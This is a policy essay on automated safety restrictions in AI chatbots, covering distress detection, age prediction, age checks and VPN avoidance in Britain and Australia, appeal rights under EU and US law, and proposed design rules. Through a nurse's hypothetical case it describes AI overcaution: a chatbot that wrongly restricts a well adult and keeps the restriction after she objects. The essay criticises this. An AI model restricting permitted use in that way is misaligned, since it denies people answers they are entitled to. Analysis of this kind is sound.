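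Reports to other people are the hardest to judge. When OpenAI announced the router, it also promised to notify parents if its system detected that their teenager was in acute distress. Preventing a suicide matters far more than avoiding 16 awkward conversations. But a teenager may be confiding in ChatGPT about the parent who receives the alert, and teenagers who learn that it reports to parents may stop confiding in it.

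Having a person check flagged chats first would remove some false alarms. Moore and colleagues suggest that crisis responders could review these chats and join the conversation themselves. But with 800 million weekly users, the detector that wrongly flags 1% of people would send responders about 8.5 million users a week. Strangers would be reading the private conversations of roughly eight million people who were well.

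Ricardo Twumasi, who lectures in psychosis studies, told Hart that users could set boundaries while they are well, in a "digital advance directive". One person with bipolar disorder might ask ChatGPT to contact a sister if they start writing all night about a plan to become famous, while another might want it only to ask them a question. If either later objected, the chatbot would at least have that person's own earlier instructions to go by.

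## Age checks and the people who avoid them

A company's mistake about a user's age should be easier to correct than a mistaken suspicion of delusions, because a passport shows its holder's age and there is no simple test for delusions. But an adult wrongly taken for a child usually has to hand over a photograph or a document, and many would rather not. Some give up the service or accept the restrictions, and others get round the check. Children also get round it to reach what it is meant to keep from them, and a regulator may struggle to tell the two groups apart.

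### How ChatGPT estimates a user's age

OpenAI began rolling out age prediction on ChatGPT's consumer plans in January 2026. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), a model estimates whether an account probably belongs to someone under 18. It uses the account's age, the times of day the person is active, patterns of use over time and the person's stated age. OpenAI's help page *Age prediction in ChatGPT* also lists the general topics the person discusses. The prediction can override a stated date of birth, and a new prediction can reclassify someone who has been using the adult version. If OpenAI is not confident about someone's age, it applies its restrictions for under-18s.

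Apart from the stated age, these signals are only indirect evidence. A nurse who works nights, opened an account last week and wants help with a biology exam might look much like a schoolchild.

For an account judged to belong to someone under 18, ChatGPT reduces graphic violence, dangerous viral challenges, sexual, romantic or violent role play, and content that promotes extreme dieting. The account stays active and carries no advertisements. In August OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, a version that also avoids romantic language and does not imply that the chatbot has feelings (Constantin, *ChatGPT for Teens*, 2026). OpenAI enrols accounts in it automatically.

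An adult placed in the teenage version can leave it by verifying their age through Persona, an outside company that asks for a live selfie, a government identity document or both, depending on the country. Persona deletes the images within seven days and passes OpenAI a date of birth or an age estimate. After that, OpenAI stops predicting the person's age. An adult who declines stays in the teenage version unless a later prediction moves them out.

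OpenAI promised in January that wrongly classified users would "always have a fast, simple way" to restore their access. But according to its help page, adults can verify their age at any time if a new prediction moved them out of the adult version, while others should check whether the option is available to them.

Adults complained soon after the rollout. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reported that "more than a few" adult subscribers had ended up in the teenage version. One called the feature a "great way to force people to upload selfies", and another threatened to cancel if OpenAI asked for a selfie. TechRadar did not count the mistakes, and neither of OpenAI's pages gives an accuracy figure, so the share of adults misclassified could be tiny or large.

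OpenAI could also underestimate its mistakes if it counted only the ones people correct. Suppose the model restricts 1,000 accounts, of which 200 belong to adults, and half of those adults verify their age. OpenAI would see 100 mistakes. If it assumed the other 900 accounts belonged to children, it would put its error rate at 10% when the true rate was 20%. Not verifying is some evidence that an account belongs to a child, since it raises the probability here from 80% to 89%. But 100 adults would still be wrongly restricted, and the count would leave out the adults who most disliked having to verify.

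The model can also fail to identify children. For its *Report on the use of age assurance* (2026), the British communications regulator Ofcom studied four social media services that infer age from behaviour in a similar way. It compared the number of users each service protected as children with its own estimate of how many children used the service. Some services' numbers were consistently lower than Ofcom's estimates. Ofcom counted visitors who were not logged in, while the services generally did not, which may explain part of the gap. But Ofcom concluded that some services may have missed a significant proportion of children.

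Classifying users correctly does not guarantee protection either. Harrison Dupré's *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds* (2026) reports that the advocacy group Common Sense Media tested ChatGPT for Teens and found that its safeguards were not working as promised. An adult wrongly placed in the teen version may therefore be losing access because of safeguards that do not fully protect teenagers.

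### Britain's checks and the argument over VPNs

Since 25 July 2025, Britain's Online Safety Act has required services that allow pornography, or content about suicide, self-harm or eating disorders, to use "highly effective" age checks to keep children from seeing it. Services can meet this standard by estimating a user's age from their face or by matching a photo to an identity document, but not by asking users to state their age.

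Companies introduced the checks quickly. Ofcom counted 69 million completed checks on 32 services in the second half of 2025, 23 times as many as in the first half. By June 2026, 64 of the 100 most popular pornography sites had checks and another ten blocked British visitors. Estimated daily visits to adult sites had fallen by about a third. The effect on children is less clear. In late 2025, 73% of 11- to 17-year-olds recalled seeing harmful content online in the previous four weeks, compared with 70% before the checks began.

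Many people responded by using virtual private networks (VPNs), privacy tools that hide a user's real location. Ofcom now estimates that daily users of VPN apps in Britain rose from about 1.2 million before the checks to about 2.2 million afterwards. It had earlier reported that the surge was over by November, but it has since changed its data supplier, and the new data show a lasting rise. App data cannot show how many of these people are children, or why they use a VPN.

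The government commissioned a survey of 2,299 children aged 11 to 17, which became BMG Research's *Children’s circumvention behaviours online* (2026). Its figures for avoidance look much higher than Ofcom's, mainly because the two asked about different things:

| Share of children | Ages | What they said they had done | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 53% | 11–17 | Chosen a service because it had no age check or an easy one | BMG Research |
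| 39% | 11–17 | Ever got round an age check of any kind | BMG Research |
| 7% | 11–17 | Used a VPN to reach age-restricted services | BMG Research |
| 5% | 13–17 | Got round a highly effective check in the past year | Ofcom |
| 5% | 11–17 | Used a VPN in the past six months to reach content or features meant for older people | Ofcom |

Most of the avoidance behind the 39% figure seems to involve checks that only ask children to state their age, which do not count as highly effective under the Act. The figure is therefore weak evidence of how many children get round the new checks. All the figures may be too low, since children may not want to admit to breaking a rule, and most of those in BMG's survey answered after a parent had handed them the device.

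It is also uncertain whether the checks led children to take up VPNs. Internet Matters, a British online safety organisation, cites research by the charity Childnet that found no spike in first-time use among children after July 2025. But in BMG's survey, 54% of the children who had used a VPN said they had started within the past year, compared with 23% who said they had started the year before. This suggests children's use grew, though not necessarily because of the checks.

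Ministers considered restricting VPNs for children. In a consultation opened in March 2026, they asked about age limits for VPNs and acknowledged the loss of privacy for everyone else, according to TechRadar's *'No approach is a silver bullet'*. PC Gamer reported that the idea was still under consideration in June. In July, after BMG had reported, the government dropped it. The Technology Secretary, Liz Kendall, said VPNs had "legitimate privacy and security uses", as Stan recounts in *The UK drops its VPN restrictions plan* (2026). A junior minister, Kanishka Narayan, wrote to campaigners that VPNs were not the main way children avoided checks, according to the Internet Society's *UK Government Confirms It Will Not Restrict VPNs*. Biometric Update's *UK won’t ban VPNs, puts onus on platforms* reports that platforms will instead have to stop children avoiding the checks.

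Stan overstates the survey in writing that most children who use VPNs do so for privacy. Privacy was the most common reason, but only 30% of users gave it, and 22% said they wanted to reach age-restricted services. The decision was still reasonable given these numbers. Among children who had used a VPN, 56% had got round an age check by some means, compared with 33% of those who had never used one and 39% of all children. Using a VPN is some evidence that a child avoids checks, but a platform that treated every young VPN user as a rule-breaker would be wrong about nearly half of them.

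In June 2026 the British government announced that it would ban under-16s from certain social media services, and it expects the ban to take effect in spring 2027. It asked Ofcom to work out which checks can reliably show whether someone is over 16. This is difficult because many 15-year-olds have no document that proves their age, and a face changes little in a year.

### Australia's under-16 law

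Australia has had such a ban since December 2025. In July 2026 its online safety regulator, eSafety, published a survey of more than 4,000 people as part of a two-year study. More than eight in ten teenagers were still using social media three months after the law took effect, according to The News International's *Most Australian teens still active on social media despite ban* (2026). Stanciuc's *Australia’s teen social media ban works on paper, less so in practice* (2026) reports that another study found 85% of 12- to 15-year-olds still using it after six months. The law bans accounts, so these figures may include some children who watch without one.

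The number of Australian under-16s still on social media probably overstates how many are evading age checks, because many seem never to have faced one. AdNews' *Most under 16s remain online, despite social media ban* (2026) reports a commercial survey in which 78% of under-16s were still on social media, but only 31% had ever had a face scan to verify their age. Nearly half of those scanned said they could pass as over 16. So out of 100 children, at most about 15 had wrongly passed a face scan, and at least 63 were still on social media without having done so. Some of the 63 may have got past other kinds of check, but many probably faced none.

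Testers who had helped design Australia's system of age checks opened 50 accounts, and nine of the ten platforms never asked for proof of age, as Stanciuc reported in *Australia’s under-16 social media ban stumbles at the first age check* (2026). A platform might still work out a user's age later from their behaviour, which a test of new accounts would miss. Carey (2026), in *Age-verification flaws undermine Australia’s social media ban for under-16s*, also reports an analysis that found little evidence that the restrictions were working.

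The government has responded by seeking tougher enforcement. In July it defended the law by comparing it to minimum drinking ages, according to iTnews' *Gov defends social media ban after study shows most teens still online*. Presumably it meant that such laws are worth having even though some teenagers drink. But a shop that sold alcohol without ever asking for identification would be breaking the law, and nobody would call its young customers unusually rebellious.

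Australia has also taken a harder line than Britain on VPNs. In *Australia's Next Target In The War On Kids Online*, Masnick (2026) says that eSafety now treats VPN use as a compliance problem. Masnick opposes compulsory age checks and sees this as an attack on privacy tools. A regulator could have a narrower purpose, since children inside the country could easily use a platform that ignored location-hiding entirely. The danger is that the regulator starts to treat the wish for privacy as a sign of guilt.

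### What the reasons tell a regulator

Privacy is the best-documented reason for avoiding checks. Ofcom surveyed people aged 16 and over who had watched pornography online. Among current viewers who had chosen not to prove their age, 96% were concerned about their personal data, as were 96% of those who had ways of avoiding the checks. Some people may cite privacy when the real reason is embarrassment or being under 18, but the fear is reasonable. In 2025 the chat platform Discord disclosed that about 70,000 users might have had photos of their identity documents exposed. An outside company had been using the photos to review appeals about age, so those at risk included people who had tried to correct a mistake through the proper channel.

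Ofcom recommends that services explain more clearly what they do with people's data. This would help people who overestimate the risk, but it would not resolve the valid concerns of those who remember the Discord case. Asking for less data might work better. One pornography provider let users choose among five kinds of check, none of them a face scan, and 55% of the completed checks used an age estimate based on an email address. Users may have chosen this method just because it was quick. Still, if avoidance falls when a service offers a less intrusive check, the regulator learns that many people objected to the check rather than the age limit.

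Other adults cannot complete a check because they lack what it requires. OpenAI suggests that people who cannot take a selfie use a government document, but some people have neither a camera nor a suitable document. In Italy, Persona may ask for both a selfie and a document. Ofcom found that some services offered only one kind of check, and advised them to consider offering more. Failing to complete a check for this reason is not evidence of a person's age or attitude to the rule. A service could find out how common the problem is by recording where people abandon a check, since someone who stops at "upload your passport" may have no passport.

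People whom a check has wrongly classified are harder to count. Across the services Ofcom studied, an average of 57.8% of users who completed an active age check were classified as adults. The other 42% included some adults, because many services set the pass mark for a face scan well above 18 and require young-looking adults to take a second check. Ofcom could not tell how many people went on to pass one. Only six of the 32 services gave it figures on how many appeals they had upheld. An adult who fails a check and goes to another site appears only as a lost visitor, whom the regulator might wrongly count as a child kept out.

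Finally, some people avoid a check because they want what it blocks. Among children's reasons, this one most clearly supports the regulator's suspicion, but what they want varies a lot. Of the children in BMG's survey who had chosen services without checks, 52% were looking for online games and 38% for chat or messaging apps, while 21% wanted adult content. Among those who had used location-changing tools to avoid a check, 35% had most recently wanted adult content, but 23% had wanted educational or informational material. A service whose check blocks a 15-year-old's homework may be restricting too much, but a child's persistence is no reason to remove a check that blocks violent pornography.

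Children who used VPNs gave, on average, more than two reasons for doing so, so a regulator cannot neatly sort them into those who want privacy and those who want to break the rules. But the regulator can change one feature of an age check at a time, such as the documents it requires, and see who stops avoiding the check.

### The case for closing loopholes

Age checks that children can easily avoid protect few of them, and may fail those who need protection most. In BMG's survey, 51% of the children who had got round a check, or 20% of all the children surveyed, said they had then come across harmful content. Among those who had got round a check and recently seen explicit sexual content, 35% had seen it only after getting round the check. The equivalent figure for contact from unknown adults was 29%. Children who take risks may be more likely both to avoid checks and to encounter harm,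 so stricter checks would not prevent all of this. But the rules are meant to prevent these harms, and IBTimes UK's *UK Government Eyes Restrictions on Children Using VPNs to Bypass Safety Rules* reports that supporters of stricter safeguards consider preventing avoidance central to the Online Safety Act.

Loopholes also spread among children, and those in the survey had most often learned from friends how to avoid checks. Sites that obey the law lose visitors to sites without checks, so a regulator that tolerated missing checks would reward the companies that ignored the law. Ofcom followed 17 pornography sites without checks and found that traffic to ten of them had grown, in one case from nearly 10,000 daily visitors to about 25,000. In another Ofcom study, almost half of the pornography sites that children visited had no checks.

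Of the children who had got round an age check, 44% said that harder or more accurate checks would make them less likely to do it again, and only 12% said that nothing would.

A check that a determined 16-year-old can avoid may still keep an 11-year-old from coming across explicit sexual content by accident. In BMG's survey, 40% of the children who had recently seen such content had most recently come across it while scrolling, and 25% had searched for it. Ofcom found some sign that checks protect 8- to 14-year-olds. Few of them visited pornography sites, and about half of those who did went only to sites with checks and spent little time there.

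FIPR (2026), a British foundation for research on information policy, points out that closing loopholes with strict technical checks affects adults as well as children. Age limits on VPNs would have made many of their 2.2 million daily users prove their age to use a privacy tool, when only 7% of children said they used one to reach age-restricted services. Pursuing companies that have no checks is more targeted. Ofcom has investigated the providers of 88 adult services, and 73% of those services have since introduced checks or blocked British users. With this approach, adults still have to prove their age to use adult services, but not to use a VPN.

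## Rules for opting out, appealing and complaining in AI services

Ofcom can investigate a pornography site that has no age check, but an adult whom a chatbot company has misjudged usually has to complain to that same company. Suppose Marta, a hospice nurse in Lisbon, often writes to a chatbot like ChatGPT after her shifts about patients who have died and the drugs they were taking. The company's software wrongly flags this as distress and puts her account into a cautious mode, in which the chatbot won't discuss doses and keeps suggesting a helpline. She tells the company that she is well and that this is her job, but she gets an automated reply and her account stays in the cautious mode.

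This goes further than OpenAI's safety routing, which decides message by message, but is much like what happened to the adults who ended up in ChatGPT's teenage version. Several laws give people a right to reasons, to an appeal or to refuse an automated decision, but as of December 2026, none clearly gives Marta a way to get the decision reversed.

### The Digital Services Act

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) gives users the most protection when a company restricts what they post. A hosting service, which stores information for its users, must give reasons for a restriction. An online platform, which also makes that information public, must in addition run an internal complaints system and cannot let software alone decide complaints. A user who is still dissatisfied can go to an independent dispute body.

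Lawyers disagree about how to classify ChatGPT. Lorente and Gardhouse (2026), in *Between search and platform*, argue that it is a hosting service because it stores prompts at users' request. They cite the opposing view that the model, not the user, produces the text. Even on their view, private conversations do not make ChatGPT an online platform, because the public cannot find them. It does count as one for custom GPTs, which are versions of the chatbot that users build and can publish. Marta would therefore have more rights over a recipe bot she published than over her private conversations.

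A bigger obstacle is that under Article 17, reproduced in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*, a company has to give reasons only if it restricts someone because their content is illegal or breaks its terms. If it restricted Marta only because it thought she was unwell, it would not have to tell her what facts it relied on, whether software was involved or how to challenge the decision, as it would if it accused her of breaking its terms.

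The European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* announced on 31 August 2026 that ChatGPT was a "very large online search engine". By January 2027 OpenAI must assess and reduce certain risks, including those to users' mental well-being and fundamental rights. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, point out that the designation is based on the search function and that how far it covers the chat function is still unclear. These duties concern users in general, so they give Marta no appeal. They could also push OpenAI towards either more caution or less, since a cautious mode may protect one person's well-being and needlessly restrict someone else.

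According to OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter*, which covers ChatGPT, users can challenge "certain moderation decisions". OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* says the company "may notify" people of enforcement action and that they can appeal by email, but its examples of enforcement do not include moving someone to a more cautious model. It also warns that OpenAI may act against people who misuse the complaints process, for instance by sending manifestly unfounded notices. A company needs some protection from spam, but Marta might reasonably wonder whether a fifth email about the same mistake would count as misuse.

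She might also have to explain herself to another chatbot first. OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* lists an AI chat interface as the contact point for EU users and also gives a telephone number. According to a recital to the DSA in Hannes Snellman's *Due diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*, users should be able to choose a means of contact that does not rely solely on automated tools. The telephone line may satisfy this if a person answers it.

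### Data protection and the AI Act

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) fits Marta's complaint better because it does not depend on what she posted. It gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions, such as decisions necessary for a contract, but even then the person can usually give their view, contest the outcome and demand that a human look at the case.

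The GDPR covers chatbots that handle personal data, and software alone made the decision about Marta. It is unclear whether the effect on her was significant enough. Being refused a loan clearly counts, but losing frank answers about morphine for a few weeks may not. Someone who relies on the chatbot because of a disability would have a stronger case.

Other parts of the GDPR may help Marta more. She can ask for a copy of the personal data the company holds about her, which should include a label such as "possible distress", and ask it to correct mistakes. If the company justifies the profiling by its legitimate interests, Article 21 lets her object for reasons specific to her situation. The company must then stop unless it can show compelling reasons that override hers. This right comes closest to giving her refusal legal weight, because the company bears the burden of proof. But preventing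 suicide is a compelling reason, so the company may well win if it has decent evidence that its detector works for people like her.

The European Commission has proposed a data protection reform that could change these rights. Steptoe's *The European Commission published its proposed reform of the EU data protection* says the proposal would significantly alter the EU's approach to automated decisions. It was still before parliamentary committees in spring 2026, according to the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*.

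Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation, but only for significant decisions based on certain high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring. Systems that recognise emotions are on the high-risk list, but the Act defines them as systems that work from biometric data, such as a face or a voice, and typed words are not biometric data. Marta might therefore have a right to an explanation if the chatbot had inferred distress from her tone of voice, but not if it had inferred it from what she typed. Article 86 would not give her a right to have the decision reversed in either case.

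She would also have to wait. The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reports a May agreement on a new timetable. Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament and Council of the EU reached provisional agreement* says the deal also sets dates for people's related right, under Article 26, to be told that a high-risk system is helping to make decisions about them.

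### American chatbot laws

If Marta lived in California, the main law would be SB 243, the California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025). It covers chatbots that can meet a person's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. A general assistant could qualify, but the law excludes bots used only for purposes such as customer service or productivity.

SB 243 requires companies to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts, to refer those users to a crisis service and to publish details of the protocol. Marta could read those details, but the law gives adults no way to appeal a restriction or opt out. She could sue for at least $1,000 if a breach of the law injured her, but putting her in a cautious mode is not a breach.

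From July 2027, companies must also report each year how many crisis referrals they made, but not how many went to people who were not in crisis. Mistaken referrals, such as referring a nurse because she mentioned morphine, would therefore raise a company's total and make it look more vigilant.

The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* lists New York's S-3008C as another of the first companion-chatbot laws. That law also requires a crisis protocol and gives users no appeal. A bill to expand California's SB 243 deals mainly with minors and sexual content, according to the state's Senate Judiciary Committee. California's privacy regulator has adopted rules that will let people opt out of some automated decisions from January 2027, but the rules cover decisions about matters such as loans, housing, jobs and health care.

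### How often outside reviewers disagree with platforms

Nobody publishes comparable figures for chatbots, but the DSA has led to some for social media. Appeals Centre Europe, a dispute body that reviews decisions by six services, including Facebook, TikTok and YouTube, published a *Transparency Report* in 2026. *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, describes another dispute body, User Rights, where Eder and Russo work. Pingen's *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* (2026) gives the European Commission's figures for appeals that platforms decided themselves. Stieffatre's *In Europe DSA has been used past 2 years* gives the Commission's figures for dispute bodies in early 2025.

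| Who reviewed the decision | Cases | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
| The platforms themselves | 165 million | About 30% |
| Dispute bodies, first half of 2025 | More than 1,800 | 52% |
| Appeals Centre Europe, after seeing the content | 2,907 | 59% |
| Appeals Centre Europe, account suspensions only | Fewer than 150 | 35% |
| User Rights, after a substantive legal review | Not given | 72% |

These figures don't measure the error rate of moderation as a whole, because people are more likely to appeal when they think they have a good case, and those who go on to an outside body are an even more selective group. Many cases also concern content that the platform left up, where the complainant wanted more control rather than less. Dispute bodies may be biased towards users, because users pay little or nothing, platforms cover the costs, and a body that users like will get more work. Still, platforms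 reversed their own decisions in nearly 50 million cases, which they had no obvious reason to do unless many of the original decisions were wrong.

Counting every Appeals Centre decision gives a much higher figure, 88%. In 72% of its decisions, the centre found for the user by default because the platform had not supplied the content. The problem was worst for suspended accounts. More than 5,000 of these disputes fell within the centre's scope, but it had received the material it needed and reached a decision in fewer than 150. A default ruling is made without assessing whether the suspension was right, and many users who got one complained that the process had failed them.

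Winning may not change anything either, since the rulings do not bind platforms. The final outcome matched User Rights' recommendation in almost 90% of cases at TikTok but only about 13% at Meta's services. RTÉ reported that Appeals Centre Europe knew of only a "handful of cases" in which platforms had carried out its decisions to remove harmful content.

According to The Sun Malaysia's *YouTube criticised for poor cooperation in EU content dispute cases*, YouTube objected that the Appeals Centre lacked the privacy safeguards needed for sharing user data. This objection would be even stronger for chatbots, because YouTube videos are mostly public, while Marta's conversations are private and mention her patients.

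### Declining as a choice and as a bias

A company that receives thousands of complaints like Marta's has to decide how to interpret them. Researchers have approached people's reluctance to use technology in two quite different ways.

Sally Wyatt, a sociologist of technology, challenged the assumption that everyone without internet access was waiting to get it. In *Non-Users Also Matter* (2003), she distinguished four groups: people who had never wanted it, people who had tried it and given it up, people who could not get it, and people who had lost access against their will. A usage log doesn't show which group someone belongs to. It has the same record for an adult who leaves an AI service because she dislikes its cautious mode and one who leaves because she has no passport for an age check.

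In *Beyond the User* (2009), a paper for designers, Christine Satchell and Paul Dourish argued that non-use is often active and considered. They described several forms of it, including resistance, disenchantment and lack of interest. Someone who has lost faith in a product knows something about it that someone who was never interested does not, so designers should ask the two about different things.

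Research on "algorithm aversion" starts from the suspicion that people who reject an algorithm may be making a mistake. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) ran experiments in which people could earn money by forecasting accurately, for example how well business students would do. Participants who had watched an algorithm make its forecasts, mistakes included, were less willing to rely on it than those who had not, even when they had seen it beat a human. This cost them money, so it is fair to call it a mistake. However, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found that people often gave advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm.

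In those forecasting experiments, everyone wanted accurate forecasts, and the researchers could check which method was better. A company that wanted to call Marta's objection a bias would need similar evidence, such as a trial showing that people like her do better in the cautious mode by standards they accept. Without that evidence, "aversion" only means she disagrees. The non-use researchers' approach has limits too, because someone who is manic may give a fluent and considered reason for turning down help.

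In a 2018 follow-up, Dietvorst and colleagues found that people were much more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts. Marta might accept a helpline number under each answer if she could ask about doses again. But the size of the adjustment hardly mattered in the experiments, so a company could also reduce complaints by offering a setting that does almost nothing.

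### Design rules

Seven design rules would have helped Marta. All are proposals in her case, though some have counterparts elsewhere.

| Proposed rule | Closest existing rule or practice |
|---|---|
| Tell users about any restriction | DSA Article 17, for illegal content and broken terms |
| Never count an objection as evidence of the condition | Voluntary: Anthropic tells Claude that reasonable disagreement is not detachment from reality |
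| Use a reviewer from outside the team that flagged the user | DSA dispute bodies, for online platforms; human review under GDPR Article 22, for significant decisions |
| Set an expiry date | DSA Article 17, under which companies must state the duration where relevant but need not limit it |
| Let users state preferences in advance | Psychiatric advance directives, in some places |
| Publish reversal rates | DSA reports on complaints and disputes, for online platforms |
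| Review the product when many users avoid the same control | DSA risk assessments, for very large services |

**Notice.** The company would tell Marta that it had changed her settings, why, for how long and how to object. This costs little to build, but users would see every false alarm, so the company would get more complaints. The strongest objection is that a notice could shame or frighten someone who really is suicidal, or teach them what to leave out next time. Describing the mode and the topic that triggered it, without suggesting a diagnosis, can reduce the first risk. Some people will still learn to hide what they feel, although they can already infer a lot from a helpline message that keeps appearing.

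The company would infer nothing from an objection and would keep objections out of the detector's inputs and training data. This loses some information. In the earlier invented example of a detector that flagged 10,623 people, those who objected included one ill person for every eight well ones, and those who did not object included one for every 28. Counting objections would change the company's decision only for a response that helps an ill person between about 8 and 28 times as much as it hurts a well one. In that range, a company that counted objections would restrict only the people who objected, so users would soon learn not to object.

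The best argument against this rule is that an objection may contain signs of illness, such as a claim that the company is beaming thoughts into the person's head. A reviewer should be free to respond to that claim as they would anywhere else, but should not draw any conclusion from the fact that the person complained.

Someone outside the team that built the detector should decide whether it was wrong about Marta, because the team has a stake in its being right. The DSA already requires very large services to have compliance officers independent of operations, according to Council of the EU documents, but these officers monitor the company and do not hear individual appeals. A company could assign appeals to a separate department, with a dispute body as a second step.

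The workload seems manageable. If a service with 800 million users restricted 0.1% of them each month and a tenth of those appealed, it would have 80,000 appeals a month, which would take about 83 full-time reviewers at ten minutes each. Quick reviews can also be useful. In 35.8% of the cases User Rights completed, platforms corrected their own decisions early, before User Rights had to rule. But Appeals Centre Europe took 65 days on average, which would be far too slow for Marta.

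Privacy is the hardest problem with outside review. Marta could choose whether to appeal and could see which messages the reviewer would read, but her patients have not agreed to let anyone review information about them. The company should remove their names before the reviewer reads the messages. It should also let her appeal without releasing any conversation, for instance by showing that she is a nurse.

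The restriction would expire after, say, seven days unless the company ran its checks again and found new evidence. Marta's objection would not count as new evidence. A critic could fairly reply that the danger may last longer than the restriction, and that someone may go quiet because they have given up. But if a company treats silence as a warning sign, it has no way to end a restriction on a person who has simply stopped talking about death.

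**Preferences stated in advance.** While she is well, Marta could record that she writes about dying patients for work and what she wants the chatbot to do if she seems to be in trouble. Few people will fill in such a form, and it creates another sensitive record for the company to protect. The most serious worry is that someone planning suicide could use it to switch off protections. A week's delay before any weaker setting takes effect would help in sudden crises, but not when the plan was made long before.

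In California, SB 243 requires a company to refer a user who expresses suicidal thoughts to a crisis service, so the company could not honour a request never to see a helpline number again.

A simpler opt-out already exists for recommendations. Very large platforms must offer at least one version of each recommender system that is not based on profiling, and users do not have to give a reason for choosing it. A chatbot company could likewise let adults turn off guesses about their mood in ordinary conversation, while still responding to an explicit threat of suicide.

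**Published reversal rates.** The company would report how many people it restricted, how many objected, and how many of those who objected it had restricted wrongly. As with the asylums' registers of restraint, the figures would depend heavily on what the company chose to count. OpenAI's DSA report, for example, counts warnings to users as suspensions of service.

A reversal rate is easy to misread and manipulate. Suppose a company restricts 1,000 people, 50 appeal and 30 win. The reversal rate is 60%, but this shows only that at least 3% of all the restrictions were wrong. A company that made appeals harder might lower both numbers without making better decisions. Companies should therefore also have reviewers check a random sample of people who never appealed, although those people have not consented to anyone reading their conversations. Asking for volunteers would protect privacy better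 but produce a less reliable estimate.

One rule would require a company to review any control that many users avoid. If, for example, 5% of the people in a cautious mode reworded their messages to get round it or left within a week, the company would have to find out why. It could interview some of them, change one feature at a time and publish what it learned. A review would take engineers away from other work, and people could organise a campaign to trigger one.

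A stronger objection is that people also get around controls that work, as some teenagers do with age checks on pornography. So the rule should require the company to investigate why people are getting around a control, but not to remove it. The company might find that most of the people getting around a filter on drug doses are hospice nurses, crime writers and pharmacology students. It could then fix the filter for them and keep it for everyone else.

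### When an override is justified

In some emergencies, there is no time for an appeal. If Marta wrote that she had brought morphine home and would take it tonight, the chatbot should refuse to discuss doses and urge her to get help, whatever preferences she had recorded earlier. Massachusetts makes a similar exception for forced medication in emergencies. The chatbot may be wrong, because she might be quoting a patient, but going without answers for an evening would harm her far less than a failure to intervene if she were in danger, when she could die.

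This exception needs a narrow definition, or companies will apply it to every sad conversation. It should require a specific sign of serious harm in the near future. The override should last hours or days rather than weeks, and Marta should be able to find out afterwards what triggered it. Threats to other people also justify an override, since she cannot accept a risk on someone else's behalf.

Young children are a different case, because they cannot yet judge many of the risks and adults already make most decisions for them. A company may reasonably keep an eight-year-old in a restricted mode however often the child objects. A 16-year-old asking about contraception has a much better claim to an answer and to a review. SB 243 treats both alike once the company knows they are minors, and requires it to remind them at least every three hours to take a break. The reminder is required "by default",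 which suggests that somebody may turn it off, but the law does not specify whether the parent or the child can do so.

A child's complaint can also reveal a fault in the product, even when the restriction should stay in place. If eight-year-olds keep leaving the children's mode because it will not explain where a dead pet has gone, the company can keep them in the mode and write a better answer.
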